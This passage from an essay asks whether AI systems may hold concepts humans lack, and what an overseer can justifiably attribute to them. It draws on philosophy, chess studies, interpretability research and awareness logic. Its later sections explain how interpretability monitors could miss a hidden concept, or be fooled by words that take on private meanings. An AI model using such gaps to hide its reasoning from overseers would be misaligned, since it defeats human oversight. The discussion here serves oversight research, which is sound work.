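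Nagel's case shows that the idea of a permanent limit on concepts makes sense and that some people have such a limit. It also makes similar limits plausible for other adults, since it would be a surprising coincidence if ordinary adult ability were just enough to grasp everything. One could reply that adults differ in kind from nine-year-olds because they can use writing, mathematics and computers to build up ideas that nobody could hold in mind at once. Either way, the case does not show where the limits lie or that any AI has concepts beyond them.

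In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human minds are *cognitively closed* to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, meaning that our ways of forming concepts can never extend to a grasp of it. He argues that introspection can't reveal this property because it acquaints us with experiences but not with the brain. Observing the brain can't reveal it either, because observation doesn't acquaint us with experiences, and any concept we introduce to explain what we observe will be another physical one.

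If McGinn is right about how people form concepts, there is at least one property that no person could grasp. But that premise is hard to check, because someone may yet form a concept in a way McGinn did not consider. Nagel (1998) calls his own position close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism". He thinks we would need a view of the brain that let us see it as tasting chocolate, and that such a view is currently inconceivable. The two largely agree about what is missing, but McGinn thinks people can never acquire it, while Nagel is willing to hope that they will.

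### Whether more capable systems have stranger categories

AI researchers disagree about a related idea, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which is roughly the claim that very different minds will come to use similar concepts if they live in the same world. Wentworth and Lorell give some informal reasons to expect this. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have nearly picked out what the words refer to. They also note that a natural latent is the smallest variable that makes two observables independent, so a system that can pass on only a little information has reason to use it.

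Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts are not built from our concepts and are alien "on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, thinks this claim is the main source of their disagreement about how dangerous AI is, and gives Yudkowsky around a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right about it. If an AI's concepts did differ that much from ours, he writes, a faithful translation of a human concept into the system's own terms might be too long to fit inside the system, and the system's categories would, if anything, become more alien as it became more powerful.

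A commenter on the post who rejects the hypothesis argues that people make many errors when they predict the world with human categories, so a system that makes far fewer errors will need different ones. The commenter adds that such a system may still understand human categories, as an adult can understand a four-year-old who thinks governments do bad things because they contain evil people and wants to replace those people with good ones. Another commenter compares nineteenth-century people, who grouped symptoms into diseases, with an AI that has a detailed model of the immune system.

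These comparisons give good reason to expect concepts that nobody has translated yet. They do not support the conclusion that translation is impossible, because four-year-olds later learn the concepts they lacked, and later generations of doctors learned immunology. Even the translation that is too long to fit faces only a practical obstacle, and it would explain human concepts to the AI rather than the AI's concepts to humans. Concluding that some AI-only concepts are permanently beyond human reach requires a further premise, like Nagel's, about the limits of human minds.

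Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth was more moderate than his earlier statement. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in concepts that depend partly on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". An AI with nothing like effort may lack that concept, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them.

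A person could not acquire those seven categories by noticing what she finds easy, but she might still learn them by studying which problems the AI solves with which method. Similarly, one commenter thinks he could learn to predict what intelligent extraterrestrials value and find easy without imagining himself in their place. It is unclear whether someone who can predict in this way has the concept or only a good description of when it applies. This is a version of the earlier puzzle about when the label u stops being a mere label.

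Other commenters doubt that language models' categories will be very alien, because training a model on large amounts of English strongly favors a reliable way of translating its internal categories into English. One of them adds that a system whose concepts had nothing in common with ours could not learn from our science books and would have to discover everything for itself. This is a good objection to the most extreme view, that no concepts overlap, but a weaker one to the view that a system could have most human concepts and some others as well.

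### Content without an interpreter

Davidson thinks we cannot say what a speaker believes until we can translate her words. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from a different account of meaning, *externalism*, which holds that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on her history and surroundings. For instance, somebody can talk about gold without knowing what distinguishes it from other metals, because she learned the word from people who were in contact with gold. Cappelen and Dever argue that philosophers devised such theories with humans in mind and must remove the specifically human parts before applying them to AI.

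On an account of this kind, the medical AI could have a state that is about the scan pattern because of how training connected that state to scans, even if nobody could translate it. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever argue that large language models have beliefs, knowledge and intentions, and they end by speculating that the models may have "alien" contents beyond human conceptual schemes.

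Their approach allows for such contents but gives no example. It is also hard to apply, because the overseer has only her own vocabulary for describing what training connected the state to. She might say "whatever these scans have in common", which picks out the content without telling her what it is.

### What the overseer may attribute

If Davidson is right, the overseer is never justified in attributing an AI-only concept that she has no way of interpreting. The less of a system's behaviour she can interpret, the less reason she has to say that it has concepts at all. As in an unawareness structure, an AI that shared none of her concepts would seem to her to be aware of nothing. Davidson would say that she could never have grounds to think otherwise, while Nagel would say that she might be wrong. Davidson would still let her attribute q to the medical AI, because finding out which scans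 q applies to is a first step in translating it, and she can coin a word for it.

If Nagel is right, a human modeler may be justified in attributing to an AI a concept whose content she does not know and perhaps never will. If she has ruled out that the AI is only combining concepts she already has, she can use the label u for the concept she lacks. Halpern and Rêgo expect people to replace such labels with names as they learn more, but on Nagel's view she might learn a great deal about u and still be unable to acquire the concept.

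On either view, it is hard to justify the further claim that *no* person could ever grasp the AI's concept. Teaching it to one person would refute the claim, but a failure to teach it may only mean that the lessons were bad or too short. The AI's own claim that the concept is beyond us would raise the same doubts as the Saturnian's report about Plutonian. The best support would be a general account of how people form concepts, like McGinn's but better confirmed, together with evidence that people could not form the AI's concept in that way. Without that support, an overseer should report that nobody has understood the feature of the AI so far, and describe what they tried, rather than report that humans cannot understand it.

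## Evidence on whether AI systems hold concepts people lack, and whether people can learn them

The most direct test of whether people can learn an AI's concept is to try to teach it to them. Chess suits this test because the best programs are much stronger than any person, and a teacher can easily check whether a pupil has found the program's move.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

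AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for concepts that people lack and then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters. They found and filtered the concepts as follows:

1. **Choosing positions.** They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The stronger version has probably learned something that matters in such a position.
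2. **Extracting a candidate.** When AlphaZero looks ahead, it compares a best line of play with worse ones. Its network turns each position along a line into a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The researchers looked for a vector (a direction in the space of activations) that gives the better line a higher score than the worse one, with as few non-zero entries as possible. This is a problem in convex optimisation, which a computer can solve reliably.
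3. **Testing whether it can be taught.** They took the positions that scored highest on the candidate and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on them, one that did not yet find the right moves there. They kept the candidate if this student learned more about such positions than a student trained on unrelated ones.
4. **Testing whether it is new.** They ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and worked out the main directions in which the activations vary in each set. They kept the candidate if AlphaZero's directions could reproduce it more accurately than the human ones.

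The four grandmasters had all won world titles. Each tried to solve positions that illustrated several of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them, because nobody had words for them. All four solved more positions after studying the solutions than before.

Four players are too few to show how much a typical grandmaster would gain from the lessons. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would be a one in sixteen chance of all four doing better. The journal version, *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), calls the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

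The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the number of players. The grandmasters may have improved because they learned the particular concepts, or just because they learned that the right moves in these puzzles are the sort a computer would play. To tell which, one could show other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and give them the same final test. If they improved as much, the concepts would explain little of the first group's improvement.

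It is also uncertain whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts to begin with. The novelty filter measures what turns up in human games, and a player may conceive of an idea but never play it because she thinks it is bad. Suppose a candidate concept amounts to giving up a piece for a better position slightly more often than people do. Every grandmaster already has the concepts of a piece and a better position, so a pupil who learned this would change how she weighs familiar considerations without becoming aware of anything new in the formal sense.

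The teachability filter also limits the result, because Schut and colleagues discarded any candidate concept that the student network failed to learn. Some of these were presumably noise, but others may have been real concepts that are hard to learn from examples. We therefore can't infer from the study what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. I think the study does give fairly good evidence that AlphaZero relies on patterns that the best players overlook and can begin to use after a short lesson. So the fact that nobody has understood a concept yet is a poor reason to conclude that nobody could.

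*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), a later study, looked instead for human concepts inside a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien" representations. Familiar concepts may be harder to detect there because unfamiliar ones replace them, or because the network stores the familiar ones in a more complicated form.

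### New words for a model's concepts

Grandmasters who learned one of AlphaZero's concepts would still need a way to talk about it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that machines handle badly. They assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, and they cite the chess study, which Kim also worked on, as an example of people learning alien concepts.

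Hewitt and colleagues want new words partly because old ones mislead. Researchers once found a single unit in a network whose activity matched the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet found. This advice is sensible for the hospital's overseer too. If she calls the AI's scan pattern "inflammation" because the two often occur together, she may stop noticing the scans where they don't.

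They also consider the objection that existing words are enough because a longer phrase can always describe a new thing. They accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that such phrases are too cumbersome to think with, as if people had to describe a house each time they wanted to mention one. That is a good argument for coining words, but it weakens the case that people lack the concepts. If a long description in existing words captures the AI's concept exactly, people already have all its parts and, on the usual assumption, are aware of it.

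Researchers demonstrated one way to coin such a word by adding a new entry to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents every word as a vector. They trained only the new word's vector, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contain the word. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

Two of their experiments teach the model a human concept. In one, the new word means making sure a response has the requested length. Google's Gemma model never met the test's length limits when prompted in ordinary English, but met them much more often with the new word. In the other, the word means variety, and the model has to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the right number within 10 guesses. Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance was only about 20%. With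 the new word in the prompt, its guesses became much more varied.

A third experiment tries to convey a concept from the machine to people. Gemma wrote several responses to each of many instructions and then scored them. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, so that it would mean roughly "good by Gemma's scoring". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, they got an effusive one in rich language. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, the model refused to give a recipe, on the stated grounds that it could not provide unsafe ones. Gemma gave the first kind of response an average score of 3.8 and the second kind 3.2.

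This is a neat way to find out what a model favours, but it didn't uncover a concept that only AI systems have, because a reader can say in ordinary English how the two responses seem to differ.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word that made a small Gemma model answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. Its suggestions included "absence", "no" and "lack". The researchers replaced the new word with "lack" and asked for "a lack answer", with no further training. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts that the answers became substantially shorter. The researchers call such a word a *machine-only synonym* because it works on the model although people would not expect it to.

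People already have the concept of a short answer and know the word "lack", but they didn't know that the word has this effect on the model. That fact is surprising, but anybody can state it, so the example doesn't show that the model has a concept people don't have. It does show that a model may use an English word in a way its readers would misunderstand, which is a problem for any method that relies on a model to explain itself.

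### Looking for concepts before knowing what they mean

All the methods so far start from a task that people understand, such as winning at chess or giving good answers. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that this skews the search. Researchers looking for a concept in a network usually begin with a human one, such as refusal or deception, and gather examples of it. Even when they begin without labels, they tend to count a structure as a success only if somebody can name it afterwards. So researchers may keep finding familiar concepts more because of their methods than because of what the models contain.

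This is a fair point about how to read the record. It removes a reason to think AI-only concepts are rare, but it isn't evidence that they are common.

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish several things people might mean by calling an AI alien. It might have unusual abilities, or goals that differ from ours, or it might come up with ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once they hear them. None of these requires a concept that people lack. They are interested in a stronger possibility. Let M be all the distinctions a model represents and uses, and let H be the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. What remains is

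X = M ∖ H

and they call its members *xeno-representations*. In the hospital, the scan pattern q would be in X.

Whether something belongs to X depends on what people can interpret at the time. If a radiologist learned q, it would move from X to H without any change in the AI. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say they don't want to declare anything permanently unknowable, so X covers both concepts nobody has translated yet and any that nobody ever could.

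They give a mathematical argument that such concepts could exist. A property of a network's internal states is the set of states that have it. If there are infinitely many states, then by Cantor's theorem there are uncountably many such sets. But there are only countably many finite descriptions, since each is a string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

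The argument is valid but shows very little about AI. A mercury thermometer whose level can vary continuously also has uncountably many sets of possible levels, most of which have no finite description. Nobody would conclude that the thermometer has concepts we lack, because it doesn't use those sets for anything. A real network also stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number N of states and 2^N properties, and one could in principle describe each property by listing its states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that only experiments can show which properties a trained model uses.

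They sketch how such experiments might go. Applied to the medical AI, the procedure would be roughly this:

1. Engineers look for an internal pattern of activity that recurs reliably across many scans, without asking what it means.
2. They strengthen or suppress the pattern and check whether the AI's choices change, say by giving drug b more often. They also make equally large changes in random directions, to rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect.
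3. They repeat the test on new scans, with the outcome they will measure fixed in advance. If they search through thousands of patterns and outcomes, some will seem to be related by chance.
4. Only then do they ask radiologists what the scans have in common. The pattern is a candidate for X if it stays stable and keeps its effects while the radiologists' labels are poor or keep changing.

Such a result would be much better evidence than the drug choices alone, because it would tie a particular internal state to the AI's behaviour. The last step is the weak one, because radiologists might disagree for reasons other than lacking the concept. The examples might be badly chosen, or the pattern might combine several ordinary features that nobody thought to combine. Pierucci and colleagues also do not say how to tell when a human concept is "adequate", although the definition depends on this.

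They report no experiments, and their examples are hypothetical. In one, a single internal feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, a legal exception that changes how one reads a rule, and a late branch in a computer program. People would call this "violated expectation", but the model might group the cases by something more exact. In another, a feature they call an "echoid" makes distant words more likely to share a particular letter. They acknowledge that one can describe this feature completely in human terms, which makes it an odd example of a class defined by the lack of an adequate human concept.

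The cited research on real systems is more informative. Some of it concerns smell, for which people have few words. One group trained a neural network to map molecules so that those that smell more alike are closer together. The map also predicts how the noses and brains of quite different animals respond. It probably contains distinctions that no language names. But it succeeds partly because it matches what people can smell, so it is better evidence that people lack words for some distinctions they can smell than that the network has distinctions people lack.

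In other experiments, researchers trained several AI agents to cooperate and let them invent their own signals. Some agents reached nearly perfect scores with signals that the researchers found hard to interpret, and agents that started out with human language drifted away from it when the training rewarded only success at the task. Such training pushes agents towards categories that suit them rather than human readers. But a code that people can't interpret may just express ordinary content in an unfamiliar way, as a cipher does.

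### Checking whether machine-made labels name human concepts

One could instead try to build a model out of concepts that people recognise. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a language model with a fixed list of 33,732 labelled concepts built into it. No person could write labels for so many, so they had language models tag millions of passages of text. They then grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped about 17,000 that another model judged incoherent, had a model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.

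A language model can produce a fluent name for almost any group of words, even a group that corresponds to nothing people would recognise. A second language model checking the name may make the same mistake, so Madsen and colleagues tested the labels on people.

Each concept had a list of the words that were unusually common in passages with that concept, as measured by *lift*, a word's frequency in those passages divided by its frequency overall. Nine people saw these lists for 100 concepts, without the labels. They gave each list a name and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly it formed a recognisable concept. Of their ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2.

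Eight people then rated how well several names fitted the same list, without knowing where each name came from. This part covered 34 concepts:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model's label | 3.98 |
| Name written by another person | 3.50 |
| Label of a different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Label of a nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |
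| Deliberately vague filler | 1.62 |

The raters gave the wrong labels low scores, so they weren't just approving anything plausible. When they compared the machine's label with a person's, they preferred the machine's with probability 0.62. This is good evidence that most of the tested labels name something people recognise, though the 34 concepts tested are only about one in a thousand of the whole list.

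The test is less useful for finding concepts that people don't recognise. If a list of words reflected a real distinction that no human draws, the raters would have found it as incoherent as noise and given it a 1 or a 2. The earlier step that dropped 17,000 incoherent clusters would have removed such a list before anybody saw it. The procedure selects for human concepts, as its designers intended, so the finished list can't show whether there were others.

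Steerling-8B does leave room for others. At each point in a text, it splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for "unknown" concepts that the model forms on its own, and ε is the remainder. The unknown concepts far outnumber the labelled ones. Because the model's final step is linear, the score it gives any possible next word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

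Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts by adding the sizes of the contributions from labelled and unknown concepts, then dividing by the total, which also includes a remainder. If labelled concepts contribute 2 points to a word, unknown concepts 7, and the remainder 1, the measure is 90%, although people have labels for only 20% of what drove the prediction. An overseer who read that 90% of a prediction "comes from concepts" could easily take this to mean concepts she knows.

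Many of the unknown concepts may be familiar things that the list left out, so they aren't necessarily AI-only concepts. The design makes this easier to investigate because each unknown concept has its own vector, which researchers can strengthen to see what the model writes.

Madsen and colleagues also find that larger models trained with more computation detect the labelled concepts more accurately, and that the vectors for those concepts point to more closely related words. This runs against the suggestion that systems become more alien as they become more capable. But they trained these models to use human labels, so the result shows that training for human concepts can keep them in a larger model, not what an ordinary model would do. The closer match with related words is the most interesting part because the training didn't directly aim for it.

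### Do models trained separately agree with one another?

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that separately trained models will arrive at many of the same categories. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, models' internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable, even if they differ in design or in whether they learn from pictures or text.

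One way to test whether two models represent things similarly is to compare which items each represents as most alike. Given 1,000 photographs with captions, a researcher finds the ten photographs that a vision model represents as most similar to each photograph, and the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to its caption. The researcher then counts how many of the ten photographs and ten captions belong to the same pairs. Two models with nothing in common would agree on about one in a hundred. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models agree more.

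Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Many measures of similarity go up when models get deeper or wider, even if the models have no more in common. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each photograph went with the wrong caption, calculated how much similarity remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

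After the correction, measures that compare the overall shape of two representations no longer showed much convergence. Models still agreed about which items were neighbours, even between vision and language models, but not about how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

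Other researchers have since questioned how to interpret the difference. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that held up differ from those that did not in what they compare, as well as in whether they look at close neighbours or at the whole. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes that there is no single fact about whether two models agree. It suggests asking which of many possible tests of agreement they pass, and expecting the answer to depend on their training. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only on the measure that counts shared neighbours, and that nobody agrees on what the models are converging towards.

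There is solid evidence that separately trained models group many things alike. A large model's concepts are therefore unlikely to have nothing in common with those of other models, which fits the chess research, where engines were found to represent something like king safety. A comparison with people would be more useful to an overseer, and there is some evidence on that too. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) cites 2024 work that found that networks that resemble one another also predict activity in human brains. But the tests above compare models with one another, and Huh and colleagues mentioned brains only briefly, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) observes. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that no person draws.

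High average agreement is also compatible with an AI-only concept. Suppose the medical AI and a radiologist agree on nine of the ten nearest neighbours of every scan, and the AI's tenth is always a scan that shares the pattern q. Their agreement would be 90%, yet the AI would still have a concept that the radiologist lacks. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence* addresses part of this problem by measuring agreement for one picture at a time, which can identify the pictures that models agree on and those they don't. An overseer could use such a measure to find the scans where an AI and her colleagues differ most, and begin her search for q there.

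Disagreement over which cases are most alike wouldn't settle the matter either, because people can have the same concepts and weight them differently. Two doctors who both know about age and blood pressure may differ over which patients are most alike because one gives age more weight.

### Proofs that people did not find

Mathematics is a more demanding test of whether people can follow an AI, because AI systems have now solved problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n statements can be made true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis said that the time needed by any method must also grow exponentially. Aaronson (2026), a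 computer scientist, reports that the model's algorithm takes time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log(n)), which is slower than any exponential rate.

Specialists have been able to follow at least some of what these systems produce. Earlier in 2026, another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Pierucci and colleagues report that mathematicians outside the company checked and analysed its argument the same year. That would be unlikely if the argument had needed a concept that takes people ten years to learn.

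It is weaker evidence that people learned the AI's *own* concepts, because people who study a proof may find a more familiar route to the same conclusion. Suppose an AI's argument grouped the points in a strange way, and somebody noticed that a textbook method would also work. The new proof would show that people can prove the theorem, but nobody would have needed to learn the strange grouping.

A formal proof is also a poor place to find concepts that only an AI has. Pierucci and colleagues report that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, came in September 2026 with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean starts from a small stock of basic notions, and every further notion in a proof must be defined in terms of earlier ones. As with the billion-line rule for scans, anyone who understands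 the basic notions therefore counts as aware of everything in the proof, even if it is too long to follow.

The concept might instead lie in how the AI found the proof. A mathematician might check every line and still have no idea why anyone would think of trying it. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised experts, and it went on to win the game. Everyone could see the move, but Hewitt and colleagues write that nobody yet understands the general concept behind it.

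The Navier–Stokes solution came from about ten thousand agents that exchanged millions of messages, so retracing how they found it would take a lot of work. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether people will continue to readily understand AI's discoveries, or will increasingly be able to verify results before understanding them. They don't answer the question, and they don't identify any concept in the AI proofs they mention that mathematicians have been unable to understand.

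Aaronson's reaction to the news about 3-SAT suggests a more ordinary difficulty. He compared the news to another dish arriving at an endless buffet while everyone was still struggling to digest the earlier ones. People who fall behind for this reason lack time rather than concepts, but the two problems may look much the same to an overseer who must decide something by tomorrow.

### Tools that turn internal activity into words

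Pierucci and colleagues describe two tools that could read a model's internal states for an overseer who has no time to study them. A *natural language autoencoder* writes an English description of a model's activations, then tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The better the rebuilt activations match the originals, the more information the description has preserved. The *Jacobian lens* looks for internal patterns that make particular words more likely to appear later in the model's output.

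These tools are attractive because anyone can read their results, but results written in English can also hide a concept that only the AI has. Suppose the medical AI has detected the pattern q in a scan. English has no word for q, so the tool may write "a slightly blurred edge, higher risk of relapse", which is true and sounds complete. The overseer has the concepts of a blurred edge and of relapse, so she cannot tell from this description that the AI is using a distinction she lacks. Her own formal model had the same limitation, because the AI could never appear in it to be aware of more than she was.

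The Jacobian lens has a related limit, because it picks out activity that is ready to influence what the model will say. If q affects which drug the AI selects but makes no particular word more likely, the lens will not pick it out.

Rebuilding the activations provides a partial check. If the tool describes a scan as having a blurred edge and then rebuilds the activations badly, it has lost some information, which may include q. The overseer could collect the scans with the worst rebuilds and see whether they have anything in common. But most of the loss will probably come from details that a short description omits and the overseer could have understood, such as the exact brightness of each region. The score doesn't distinguish these missing details from a missing concept.

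A good score would not rule out q either. If the part that writes the description and the part that rebuilds the activations learn together, they could come to use ordinary words with private meanings, much as "lack" came to mean something like "brief" to Gemma. The first part might write "slightly blurred" whenever the scan shows q and "somewhat blurred" when it does not. The second part could then rebuild the activations almost perfectly, while the overseer would think the two phrases meant the same thing.

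She could test for this by having somebody reword the description without changing its ordinary meaning. If "slightly blurred" and "somewhat blurred" are interchangeable in English, swapping them should make no difference to the rebuilt activations. If it makes a large difference, the words carry information that she can't read in them, and she should show a radiologist the scans where this happens.

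## Whether a system lacks a human concept or divides the world differently

If an overseer fears that an AI will ignore something she cares about, she has to search the AI for one of her own concepts. She can name r, the patient's wish to stop treatment, and collect examples of it, which she could not do for the scan pattern q. If engineers search for r and find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong part of the network, or the AI may store r in a form their method cannot read. The AI may also have everything r requires without a separate category for it, as a language can have words for "brother" and "sister" but none for "sibling".

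A wrong answer about r also does not show that the AI lacks r. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, gives the example of an investor who is sure that a firm is profitable when it is unprofitable and committing fraud. He does not know that it is profitable, and he does not know that he does not know. This meets one common definition of unawareness, but he is plainly thinking about profit. Similarly, an AI that confidently reports that a patient wants to continue, when he wants to stop, may have the concept but be mistaken about the patient.

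### Finer, coarser and crossing categories

Suppose the overseer and the AI each sort all possible patients into groups, putting two patients in the same group when the sorter's concepts don't distinguish them. In a model by Fritz and Lederman that Holliday summarises, an agent is aware of an event, such as the patient relapsing within a year, exactly when none of the agent's groups contains both patients for whom the event occurs and patients for whom it doesn't.

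The AI's groups may be *finer* than the overseer's. For example, the AI might separate patients who will relapse within three months, patients who will relapse later in the year, and patients who will not relapse. The event of relapse consists of the first two groups, so the AI is aware of it. Engineers who look for a single category covering every relapse could still fail to find one.

The AI's groups may instead be *coarser* than the human ones. If the AI puts everybody who will return to hospital within a year in one group, whether they return because of a relapse or a broken leg, then the concept of relapse splits that group, and the AI is unaware of the concept. The overseer can still describe every distinction the AI makes.

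Finally, the groups may *cut across* hers. The AI might separate patients by whether their condition will change quickly or slowly, with some relapses in each group. The AI is then unaware of relapse, and if the overseer has never thought about speed of change, she is unaware of the AI's distinction.

A search for "relapse" could fail because the AI's categories are finer than the human ones, coarser than them, or overlap them only partly. The overseer needs to know which, because an AI with coarser categories needs a new concept and one with finer categories doesn't. Partly overlapping categories are the hardest to judge, since several together may pick out a human concept that none picks out alone.

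### One AI and two choices of primitive propositions

Suppose the hospital tries another AI, whose vocabulary is {t, c}, where t is "the patient is on treatment" and c is "the patient wants this to change". A patient wants to stop treatment (r) exactly when t and c are both true. The table also includes a related human concept, w, "the patient wants to be on treatment".

| On treatment (t) | Wants a change (c) | Wants to stop (r) | Wants to be on treatment (w) |
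|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | no | no |

Suppose one modeler starts from the primitive propositions {t, r}. She finds t in the AI but nothing that corresponds to r alone, so she puts only t on its awareness list, and her model represents the AI as unaware of r. A colleague starts from {t, c}, finds both in the AI, and defines r as "t and c". Under the usual rule, awareness of t and c is enough for awareness of r, so the colleague's model represents the AI as aware of r.

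The two modelers can agree on everything inside the AI and everything it does, yet still get different answers from the rule because they chose different primitives.

Whether a concept counts as a compound can depend on which concepts a modeler starts with. Someone who starts from {t, c} can define w as "exactly one of t and c is true", and someone who starts from {t, w} can define c as "exactly one of t and w is true". Both get the same four states, and logic gives no reason to call either c or w more basic, even if a doctor would probably find w more natural. So one can't always reply, as one might about r, that the concept was a compound all along and the first modeler should not have treated it as primitive.

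A modeler could also include t, c and r as primitives and put only t and c on the AI's list. The AI would then explicitly know "t and c" about a patient without explicitly knowing r, even though r is true at the same states as "t and c". This fairly describes an AI with no ready-made category for r. Such an AI can still take a wish to stop into account, because it can respond to t and c together.

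All of this requires r and "t and c" to agree in every possible case, not just in the hospital's records. Suppose a different AI has the concepts "on treatment" and "has missed three appointments", and every patient in the records who fits both wanted to stop. The combination would match r in those records but fail for a patient who missed three appointments because her bus route had closed. That AI has a good proxy for r but may still lack r itself. More records would show the difference only if they included a patient like her.

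### Possibilities that leave things open

Holliday avoids the dependence on primitives by modeling awareness of events separately from awareness of sentences. He proposes that an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of some sentence that she understands and that expresses the event. The AI with {t, c} can express r as "t and c", so it is aware of that event whichever letters the modeler starts with.

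His model replaces complete states with *possibilities*, which may leave some things open. One possibility refines another if it settles everything the other settles, and usually something more. For example, "early relapse" and "late relapse" both refine "relapse". For each possibility, the modeler specifies which possibilities the agent can entertain there. Roughly, the agent is aware of an event E if, for any possibility it can entertain, it can also entertain the least detailed refinements in which E holds and the least detailed refinements in which E does not hold.

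In the Watson example, again the simplest case, there are three possibilities: the dog barks, the dog does not bark, and a coarser one that leaves the matter open. Watson can entertain all three if the dog barks, but only the coarser one if it does not, in which case he cannot distinguish barking from not barking. Similarly, an AI that can entertain "relapse" but neither "early relapse" nor "late relapse" cannot distinguish between the two.

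An agent can also have a narrow concept without a broader one. In game theory, every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Holliday points out that someone may be aware that Ann and Bob will play a Nash equilibrium without having the concept of a correlated equilibrium. Similarly, an AI could have a concept of viral pneumonia but none of infection, so finding the narrow concept does not establish that it has the broad one. But if there were finitely many kinds of infection and the AI had a concept of each, it would be aware of infection, because agents in the model can combine their concepts.

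Under this assumption, an agent with only a few concepts counts as aware of a very large number of events. Two independent yes-or-no concepts give four complete descriptions and 16 events, counting the trivial ones. Five give 32 descriptions and over four billion events, and an agent with those five concepts is aware of every one of them. Holliday acknowledges that his agents are logically perfect within the limits of their awareness. A real AI may never form most of these combinations, so its "awareness" of r could mean only that r is one of billions of combinations it could in principle construct.

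He also notes that an experimenter who can reliably test whether an agent is aware of any given sentence can confirm that it is aware of an event, but may never be able to confirm that it is unaware of one. She tests the sentences that express the event one by one until she finds one the agent is aware of, and the list may be infinite. In practice, the overseer could set a limit and report that the AI does not represent r by any combination of up to, say, ten of its known concepts.

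The model gives her no help with q, because a modeler still has to write down the possibilities herself.

### Carrying a goal into new categories

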